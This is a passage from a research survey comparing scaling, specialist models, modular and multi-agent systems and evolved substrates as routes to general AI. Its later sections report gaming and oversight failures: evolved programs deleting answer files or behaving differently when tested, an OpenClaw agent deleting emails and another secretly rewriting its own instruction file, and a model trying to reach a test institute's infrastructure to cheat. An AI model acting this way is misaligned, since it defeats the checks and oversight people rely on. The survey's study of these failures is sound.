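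General-purpose models also have a problem with consistency, which is clearest on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, contains 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers started from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%.

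If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions and correctly answered every variant of the others, the two figures would be the same. The drop means that failures are scattered across many questions the model can often answer. For comparison, a model with an independent 97% chance on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. An employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised cares about its worst performance, and a narrow specialist with a well-tested range of inputs may still be the safer choice.

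### How much came from computing power

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same amount of computing, rather than from using more computing. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier that year used under 10^26 operations in training. That is at most about five times the computing used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index, while the leading models of 2026 score over 160.

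This fits poorly with the simplest version of the scaling argument, in which clever techniques matter little. Amodei, who runs the company where Kaplan is chief scientist, defended a similar version in February. The two views are easier to reconcile if better data count as part of scaling, as they did on Amodei's list. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and technique by combining training recipes from different years with public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

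If those gains multiply, they come to a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. The difference may be partly because Patel and Han only used runs of up to 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations bring a large benefit only in big models. His hypothetical example is a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. In such cases, the contributions of computing power and algorithms can't be fully separated, because the algorithm's benefit depends on how much computing power is used.

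Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a lot of it to discover which ideas work at scale. Supporters of substrate-based routes can take some encouragement from his account, because new ideas could matter as much as bigger budgets. But the ideas behind these gains improved a kind of model that already worked, and much of the measured improvement came from better collections of human text.

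### The case for specialisation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects general intelligence as a goal. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of relying on language models. The paper instead proposes building a system that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. The measure of success would be how quickly the system learns new skills.

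Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. They conclude that humans are bad at chess, because an ordinary computer program easily beats Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has objected that the brain is general in Turing's sense and could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Their argument is stronger than his, because even many systems that can't do anything useful are general in Turing's sense.

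They then give three reasons why specialists should win:

- No algorithm is best for every problem, and a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.
- Training on several tasks at once can cause *negative transfer*, in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity and performance falls. Large models that send each input to selected groups of parameters have partly accepted this by specialising internally.
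- AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. A system that also had to fold laundry would probably fold proteins less well.

The first reason relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which have little bearing on the tasks people care about, and no developer is trying to cover infinitely many tasks. Negative transfer is real, but the contest results show that general models can outperform specialists despite it. A general model overtook a programming specialist within months, and general models reached olympiad gold and could also write essays and debug software. Transfer between tasks evidently helped them more than competition for capacity hurt them. The paper is right about proteins so far.

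Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat LeCun's argument that errors in language models grow exponentially with the length of the output. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. By that formula, a proof of 10,000 tokens would need an error rate below 0.007% per token to have an even chance of being correct. The formula assumes that any wrong token makes the whole answer wrong and that the model never corrects its mistakes. Reasoning models do correct themselves, and the computer-checked proofs among OpenAI's manuscripts would be hard to explain if they didn't.

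Other parts of the paper are more convincing. It distinguishes specialised knowledge from specialised focus, so its argument is compatible with Sutton's Bitter Lesson. Designers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model can still benefit from working only on proteins. The paper also warns that too many researchers are working on one architecture, and mentions evolutionary search as a way to surpass people without imitating them. These points make a reasonable case for funding substrate research, though LeCun and his colleagues themselves favour networks that learn a compact model of how the world works.

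### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers doubted in early 2025 that scaling would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed the field for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed at this. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. People chose whether to take part, so the result may not represent researchers in general. Only a small minority of respondents worked at the companies training the largest models.

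The question's wording matters as much as the sample. Respondents could take "current AI approaches" to mean bigger versions of GPT-4, or to include reinforcement learning on reasoning, which had appeared in public models only a few months earlier. They could also take "scaling up" to exclude the algorithmic progress that Kaplan considers dominant. Someone could therefore answer "unlikely" and still expect the companies that build large language models to reach general intelligence by improving those models.

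Opinion can also move quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys published AI researchers about when machines will have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. The median date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, started publishing results in November 2025. It mostly asks several hundred experts to forecast measurable outcomes, so their forecasts can be checked later.

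When AAAI published its result in March 2025, the best model on Epoch's index scored about 145, and no general model had won a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The 76% figure is therefore weak evidence of what researchers would answer at the end of 2026. An answer of "unlikely" also doesn't show which alternative the respondent had in mind.

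## Systems built from specialised modules

Someone who doubts that scaling will be enough might expect general intelligence to come from many narrower systems working together. Engineers could build and test the parts separately, and the brain's specialised regions give the idea some biological support. The main proposals differ in what the parts are and what makes the whole system general.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a huge collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent. An agent called Builder, for example, makes a tower of toy blocks by switching on three others: Begin chooses a spot, Add puts another block on top, and End decides when the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, which are also useful for many other jobs. Minsky thought that some of the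 most important steps in a child's development come from new managing agents that use existing skills in new ways. Much of the theory is too loosely specified to implement as a program.

### Services that build other services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a system whose parts are spread across a whole economy. Drexler pointed out that AI already consisted mostly of services such as translation, image recognition and search, and that simpler services can combine into complex ones. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, generality comes from the service of developing new services. His slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* put it as "Automated service development is general intelligence". When no existing system covers a task, the development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, propose a design, then build and test a product that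 only has to do that one task.

This separates development from use. A translation system doesn't need the machinery to retrain itself, and developers can test a stable product thoroughly before they release it.

Drexler argued that combining well-focused abilities is the best way to get broad ones. Parts of his argument have held up poorly, because single language models now provide many of the services he listed, including translation. But a language model that writes and tests a program for one job, as Frieder's agents do for puzzles, comes close to his development service.

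### Six modules in one agent

LeCun's design puts the modules inside a single agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six of them. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and short-term memory keeps track of it. The actor proposes actions, the world model W predicts their results, and the cost module C scores how bad each predicted state would be. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. In simplified form, planning works like this:

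```
s(t+1) = W( s(t), a(t) )
choose a(0), a(1), a(2), ... to minimise C(s(1)) + C(s(2)) + C(s(3)) + ...
```

Gradients can flow between the modules, so the agent can calculate how a small change to an action would affect the predicted cost. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* notes that every module is a trained neural network except the actor and a hard-wired part of the cost module. People design how the modules fit together, while training determines most of what they compute.

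Generality depends on the configurator. In VentureBeat's example, an agent has to drive in a nail without a hammer. The configurator would set the perception module to look for heavy, solid objects, the actor to plan how to pick one up, and the cost module to check that it is easy to handle and within reach. Meta AI acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to build or train the configurator.

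### Many algorithms over one store

OpenCog Hyperon lies between a modular system and a substrate. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a shared knowledge store called the Atomspace, which many algorithms read and change. If the store contains "Sam is a frog" and "Sophia is a robot", a short program can search for anything that fits "x is a robot" and produce "I know Sophia the robot". Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are also part of the Atomspace, so they can rewrite each other as well as the data.

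Goertzel and colleagues expect generality to come from *cognitive synergy*. When one method gets stuck, the system translates the problem into a form that suits a different kind of memory and learning. For example, a problem that logical reasoning can't solve might go to a method that evolves programs. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds a "neural space" that lets Hyperon use outside networks such as language models.

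Like a universal cellular automaton, Hyperon keeps programs and data in one medium. But Hyperon has no locality, because a query can search the whole store. People also choose its main algorithms.

Goertzel came to this design after trying something closer to a pure substrate. His self-organising pattern recognisers of the early 1990s had no practical use. Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run such agents across the internet, was too much for the technology of the time, and its successor was more structured. He recalls that "achieving anything with self-organizing systems was immensely challenging". His experience carries some weight because he wanted substrates to work, but it doesn't rule them out, as computers have improved enormously since then.

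### The combination problem

Clune's objection that a part may help in one combination and do harm in another applies to all these designs, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of modules. With n modules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Modules | Pairs | Groups of three | Complete systems, if each module has three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 78 | 286 | 1.6 million |
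| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 5 × 10^47 |

A laboratory could test 78 pairs of modules, and perhaps even 4,950, but not every complete system, and a fault may appear only when many modules run together. Clune adds that even projects that joined six to thirteen building blocks couldn't measure what each block contributed. He also thought the work would need a large team on one project for years, like the Apollo programme, while research institutions rewarded small teams and frequent papers. That part of the objection has weakened, because leading AI companies now put far more people and money behind a single system than they did in 2019.

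Software engineers routinely limit this growth in pairwise interactions by giving modules a standard interface, so that each module has to work with the interface instead of with every other module. A hundred modules then need 100 tests instead of the 4,950 needed to cover every pair. This works well when the interface captures everything that matters about a module's behaviour. It is less reliable for systems that exchange instructions in ordinary language, because two agents can follow the same message format and still interpret an instruction differently.

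Another reply is to let the system learn the coordination. If developers train the modules together, gradients adjust each module to the others, so no one has to list the combinations. LeCun's design and many large language models rely on this joint training.

Chang, who wants to add a control layer to a language model, has proposed a test of how much coordination matters. On CausalT5k, a causal reasoning benchmark, leading models scored at least 96% on questions about what they could observe, but only 20% to 75% on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Chang predicts that scaling and reinforcement learning alone will never bring this gap below 10 points, while adding the control layer would close most of it. The prediction is bold because larger models have already overcome many weaknesses.

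### Mixtures of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the parameters in each layer. A *mixture of experts* replaces part of the layer with several parallel networks, the experts, and a small router that chooses between them. Suppose the router gives four experts the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token and keeps the best two. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

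```
weight of expert 1 = e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) = 0.73
weight of expert 2 = e^1 / (e^2 + e^1) = 0.27
output             = 0.73 × expert 1  +  0.27 × expert 2
```

The model doesn't use the other two experts for that token, so it can have many more parameters without much more computation. Drexler cites a 2017 result by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, in which the method increased a model's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

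The router and the experts learn together from the same prediction errors, without anyone assigning the experts their specialities. An extra rule usually stops the router from sending nearly everything to a few experts. The resulting division of labour can look strange to people. The French company Mistral found that its Mixtral model used much the same experts for texts on biology and philosophy, although the router did respond to features such as the indentation of computer code.

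A mixture of experts counts as a scaled model with modules inside, because it has one training objective and one set of data, and its experts can't do anything useful alone. It is good evidence that specialisation helps and that training can produce it at a very large scale. It gives much less support to systems in which people choose the modules and their jobs.

### When several agents beat one

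Developers now often build modular systems from language-model agents, each with its own instructions, tools and memory. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers together. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams discussed the problem, and hybrid teams did both. The researchers tested 260 configurations, using up to nine models on six sets of tasks, and kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same.

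| Tasks | Best reported team, compared with one agent | Worst reported team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the average score rose from 35% with one agent to 63% with a centralised team, because agents could examine filings, news and other sources at the same time. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft a wall in three turns. A team divided the recipe lookup, inventory check and crafting among different agents, then used much of its budget on messages about steps that were barely necessary.

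Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent scored above about 45%. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best, so teams of agents may no longer help on some of the tasks where they did in 2025, though they could still help on harder ones.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of extra work, based on the agents' logs. The share of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The researchers also fitted a formula that picked the best arrangement for 87% of configurations it had not seen. It explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting its score.

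*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly found that performance rises with the number of agents, peaks and then falls, while the number of tokens grows with the square of the team's size. Equal budgets allow a fair comparison of designs, but they leave out a major reason for using teams, which is to spend far more computing on one problem at once. For example, a large number of agents produced OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem.

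### Good parts, worse wholes

Testing every agent separately doesn't guarantee that a team will behave well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team made up of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

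With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Results for a single agent, or for a team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

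Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer had one module to write, and often nobody ran the complete program on real data. Agents that noticed the missed patients were more likely to leave the problem to someone else. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

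Reviews and group chats didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. A team that missed more patients also spent less money, so the study measures which compromise the agents chose more than how competent they were. The study used only Anthropic's models.

Agents may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several users share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared one coordinator acting for everyone with a team of agents, one for each user.

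In the budget scenarios, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. Larger groups also had a higher share of idle members. With four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took some action, but with sixteen only 10% did. In another set of scenarios, agents arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had a particular request. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the order was placed in only 47–67% of cases.

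A coordinator's advantage can't come only from seeing every request in one place. In clinic scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived in several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book urgent patients in time, even though in 80% of those failures some agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

Simple fixes worked, but each suited a particular setting. Three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A team leader told to put the most valuable work first helped with the shared budget. Letting only a leader place the group's order made almost no difference, but making agents read their messages before ordering worked much better. The agents already had a standard way to communicate, yet the researchers still had to diagnose the problem in each setting, which supports Clune's worry about interactions.

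### Patchwork AGI

A modular system might also become general without anyone planning it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis. General ability would first appear across a network of agents, none of which has it alone. An agent that couldn't do a task would pass it to one with the right skill or tool, or split it among several others. For a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them with code, and a fourth assign the work and write the summary.

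Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to favour networks of specialised agents, because using the most powerful model for every small job is wasteful. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easier for agents to find and use each other's tools and skills. A network could become more capable gradually, or suddenly if it adopts a better way of assigning tasks. People might not notice at first, since there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone.

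Existing teams of agents don't clearly meet that standard. Kim and colleagues found that a team did much better at financial analysis than a single agent, but the single agent, with the same tools, already succeeded about a third of the time. Single models have also improved a great deal on Epoch's index since the hypothesis appeared, which makes it less likely that a network of much weaker agents will reach general intelligence first.

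*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills can come close to the performance of a multi-agent team while using far fewer tokens. The agent starts to choose skills badly when the library grows too large, especially if many skills have similar meanings. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps.

Like a substrate, patchwork AGI would have a division of labour that nobody designed. But its units would probably be large pretrained models, so much of its capability would again come from scaling.

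### Choosing the parts in advance

Modular systems can be useful long before they are general. A translation service is worth having even if nobody connects it to anything else, and its developers can test, repair or replace it. Substrates offer no such practical benefit along the way. For example, the coloured row that computes remainders has no obvious use, and nobody knows whether it is a step towards anything larger.

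Someone designing a modular system has to decide what the modules should be. LeCun's six modules only partly match the six basic functions that Page derived from living things. If a design lacks an important function, improving the existing modules may not supply it. Evolution in a substrate could produce a structure that no designer would have thought of, and this happened on a small scale in Avida. But the evolved structure is hard to take apart. Most of the instructions behind the evolved EQU function also served simpler functions, so an engineer who changed an instruction to repair one function could easily break another.

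## Cases where evolved systems did something unintended

An evolved system, whose structure nobody designed, may also behave in unwanted ways. Researchers who use evolutionary search have known this for decades, but mostly through funny stories, because published papers usually describe only the experiment that eventually worked. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

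### High scores for the wrong behaviour

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which sometimes produced a motionless tower. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some creatures did nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air without a jump.

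GenProg repairs faulty programs by mutating them and keeping the versions that pass more tests. The tests for one sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list. In another repair experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare.

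In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. He found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. The evolved controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator treated a terrible landing as a perfectly gentle one.

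In Avida, Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he tested the mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then started to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria randomised the inputs, but programs then evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The soup programs that skipped copying during tests had evolved similar behaviour.

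In all these cases, selection acted on a measured result that differed from the intended one. A candidate that scores well gets copied, however it got the score. A loophole is often easier to reach than a real solution, just as falling over takes less control than walking.

The same process also produces welcome surprises, which a rule against unexpected solutions would exclude. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could cope with damage. They assumed that it couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but one simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

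One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen even with a sensible-looking score, but these cases don't show how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues selected the stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. The team thinks surprises are common and suggests surveying researchers to find out. They may well be right, since many failures are never published.

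### Spinning and freezing in emergent models

In early runs of 2026 experiments by Bocchese and colleagues, the 19-cell row that balances a pole relied on output values of around one millionth. Tiny numerical errors could change which way the cart was pushed, so the researchers altered the decoder to push it in a random direction whenever the output was close to zero. After that, a controller needed clearly positive or negative outputs to do well.

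Some early foraging agents spun in place instead of exploring. Bocchese and colleagues added a penalty for persistent turning, which greatly reduced the problem, but trained agents could still get stuck turning, mostly in tests much longer than the training runs. The recurrent network's agents could get stuck in the same way and could also freeze after encountering poison, so these failures are not unique to substrates.

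The scoring probably encouraged them. Apart from the penalties, an agent's score was roughly the square root of the food it collected minus the square root of the poison:

```
100 food, 10 poison:   10 − 3.2 = 6.8
 64 food,  1 poison:    8 − 1.0 = 7.0
```

The second agent scores higher although it collected 36 fewer items of food. The researchers wanted to reward good judgement more than quantity, but their scoring meant that an agent lost little if it stopped foraging. All the items also reappeared in random places whenever food turned into poison or poison into food. A new item could come into a spinning agent's view or land on a frozen agent, so agents rarely had to recover by themselves. Bocchese and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but did not test them. They describe only representative runs, so the frequency of these failures is unknown.

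The 2026 experiment avoided one loophole from the 2018 collection. In an earlier experiment, food and poison always alternated, and networks evolved that ignored almost everything they sensed and reversed their last result. That trick would have failed in the 2026 experiment because its phases were of random length.

### Removing the score

Zare, like Gregor and Besse, wants evolution without a target. Without a target, there is no measured result that could differ from the intended one. A parasite in Tierra is not a failure, because Tierra's programs had no task beyond surviving. But this approach gives researchers no direct way to select for a system that can translate or prove theorems.

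Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe this as a tension between creativity and control. They distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the system selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. If someone had started evolution on Earth in the hope of producing kind and intelligent beings, it would still have selected for survival and reproduction, and the resulting humans would still use birth control. When developers train an image classifier, they can reward accuracy, which is close to what they want. In an open-ended search, the conditions they set are only a guess about what might eventually lead to intelligence, so the result can differ more from what they hoped for.

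Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such differences are always bad. They point out that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, comes from humans pursuing more than reproduction. This example offers limited reassurance, because humans are judging the outcome by their own values. If artificial agents diverged in a similar way, they would be departing from what people intended.

Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which offers some hope that people could steer the products of an open-ended search afterwards. Intervening in a whole ecosystem is harder. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads failed to control it and did great damage. Ecoffet and colleagues give few confident recommendations. One experiment they propose is to run a search for a while, copy it several times, and continue each copy with different random numbers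 to see how far the copies diverge.

In Avida, a small system, the logic function EQU evolved in only about half of the populations. Lehman and colleagues add that the solutions differed unpredictably, using between 17 and 43 instructions. A researcher could have predicted that EQU was likely to appear somewhere, but not in which population or in what form.

### Warnings about the route as a whole

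Clune considers his own proposal more dangerous than building AI piece by piece. He worries that someone could combine the right ingredients with enough computing power and start a runaway process without realising it. He also thinks that if fierce competition turned out to be the fastest way to produce intelligence, it could produce violent or deceptive agents. Sara Mitri and colleagues saw a simple form of deception in robots that searched for food and could switch on a blue light. When some robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competitors evolved to light up next to poison.

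Clune also worries that evolution might cause a great deal of suffering if the simulated agents can feel. He published the proposal anyway because he expects new technology to do more good than harm, and thinks people will probably pursue this route whether or not he describes it.

Clune's comparison of evolved systems with systems built piece by piece matters less now that large language models get their abilities from training. He acknowledged that existing neural networks were already so hard to understand that an evolved system's extra obscurity might make no difference.

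Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that a safety check on an open-ended system can become outdated. They call a system open-ended if an observer who stops learning today will always meet later products that are harder to predict, and an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. Even if developers estimate that the expected harm of the system's next products is acceptably low, that estimate may not hold for later, stranger products, so they would have to keep testing for as long as the system runs.

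There is good reason to test these systems repeatedly, but how dangerous they are depends on what their products can do and have access to, as well as on how unpredictable they are. A program that kept inventing surprising melodies would be unpredictable but harmless.

Sheth and colleagues give two examples involving OpenClaw, a language-model agent. One agent began deleting a user's emails after the software shortened its working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and people noticed only two weeks later. The first agent was pursuing an ordinary task, so its failure is better evidence about long-running agents than about evolution without a goal. The second is closer to the concern about expiring checks, because the running agent was no longer the one people had approved.

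### Large models have the same problem

Reinforcement learning also rewards measured results. A language model that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem, much as GenProg did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model being tested tried to cheat by running code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. This triggered a security alert but caused no damage.

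That is a case report too, but the institute also counts cheating attempts with an automated monitor, which it checks against examples people identified by hand. The monitor may miss some attempts, so the counts are minimum figures. Evolved systems have no comparable counts, so it is impossible to say whether they cheat more or less often than large models. A row of cells that balances a pole is harmless mainly because it can do so little. Large models are far more capable and often have access to real computers, so for now they can do more damage when they cheat.

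### How much people can inspect

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For large models, much of that evidence is the reasoning they write out before acting. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

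In a modular system, people can also read the messages between agents, but each agent may still be a large model that is hard to understand. A task-specific model can be just as hard to understand, but its answers are easier to check because its task is narrow. For example, researchers can compare a predicted protein shape with a measured one.

Unintended behavior is easier to investigate in a tiny substrate because researchers can record every cell at every step. The diagrams of the row that computes remainders show how it reaches each answer. If researchers save the starting state and any random numbers, they can also replay a failure exactly, which is much harder with an agent that has been acting on the open internet. But a complete record doesn't necessarily explain the behavior, since developers can record every number inside a large language model and still not understand why it gave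 a particular answer.

Even small evolved systems can be hard to explain. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two electrical signals apart. When he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those parts affected it electromagnetically. A simulated substrate has no such hidden physics, but the foraging grid of Bocchese and colleagues is still partly unexplained. Half of its 128 state values form a slow memory that hardly changes. Setting them all to zero made little difference at first, but over longer runs the agents' behaviour broke down completely. The memory may serve a useful function, or the rest of the system may simply have adapted to those particular values. The researchers would need two more training runs to find out.

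Larger evolved systems may be even harder to read. When evolution can lengthen programs, they tend to fill up with code that does nothing, because mutations are then less likely to hit working code. An inspector would have to find the working code among a growing amount of junk. Bocchese and colleagues say they don't know whether the readable patterns in their simplest models will persist on harder tasks, and nobody has yet shown that they do in a large substrate.

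## What a substrate would have to provide

Nobody has yet built a substrate with wide-ranging abilities, so researchers can only propose what one would need. The requirements they list overlap, but some are meant for general intelligence and others for evolution that never stops producing new forms.

### The published lists

Clune lists three "pillars" for reaching general intelligence: learned architectures (how the parts of a network connect), learned learning methods and generated training environments. He considers the environments the hardest and least studied part. Rewarding environments for making agents more intelligent gives no guidance at the start. In an example he borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone who bred bacteria by their scores on IQ tests would learn nothing from the scores.

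Clune would rather let environments and agents develop together. He helped build POET, which pairs simulated robots with obstacle courses. It makes slightly altered copies of the courses, discards those that are too easy or too hard for the current robots, and tries robots on each other's courses. A robot trained on another course often does better than the one that got stuck. But POET can only vary features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it will eventually run out of new challenges.

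Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose four conditions for endless evolution:

1. Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimum criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
3. Individuals decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the design limits how large and complex individuals can become.

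They also assume a large enough world, a genetic representation that suits evolution, and a first individual that already meets the criterion.

That paper tests only the second condition, in a simulated world called Chromaria. Each creature starts at the centre and gets one chance to plant itself where the colours roughly match its own. Creatures that succeed stay in the world and eventually reproduce. At first only the coloured border offers suitable places, but later creatures can plant themselves among earlier ones. In ten control runs, creatures couldn't sense each other, so earlier creatures created no new opportunities for later ones. After 50,000 reproductions, the creatures' positions varied 2.5 to 3.4 times as much in the ten normal runs as in the controls.

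This support is weaker than it sounds, because the control creatures had far fewer places to plant, which almost guaranteed a narrower range of paths, and because wandering more widely is not the same as becoming more complex. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) later found that results are sensitive to how strict the minimum criterion is, and warned that this sensitivity is easy to overlook in worlds where the criterion is only implicit.

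Gregor and Besse adopt the conditions about new opportunities and unlimited complexity, and add two principles. The designer should not build in individuals or an operation that reproduces them, and the basic elements should contain neural operations. Their own grid breaks the first principle, because each network is a self-contained unit with a built-in copying action. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) describes the usual conditions of variation, heredity and selection as sufficient only for a limited kind of evolution, and adds fission, fusion and cooperation.

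The lists conflict on three practical matters, one of which is whether reproduction should be built in. Soros and Stanley allow the system to create the offspring, while Gregor and Besse want reproduction to emerge. The soup experiments of Cicala and colleagues support built-in copying, at least for solving tasks.

Researchers also disagree about selection. Soros and Stanley want every individual that meets the criterion to reproduce, with no ranking. Gregor and Besse think a related system of mazes and maze-solvers behaved "somewhat like a random walk" under such a rule, and they want stronger selection. Clune wants competition within each niche and variety between niches.

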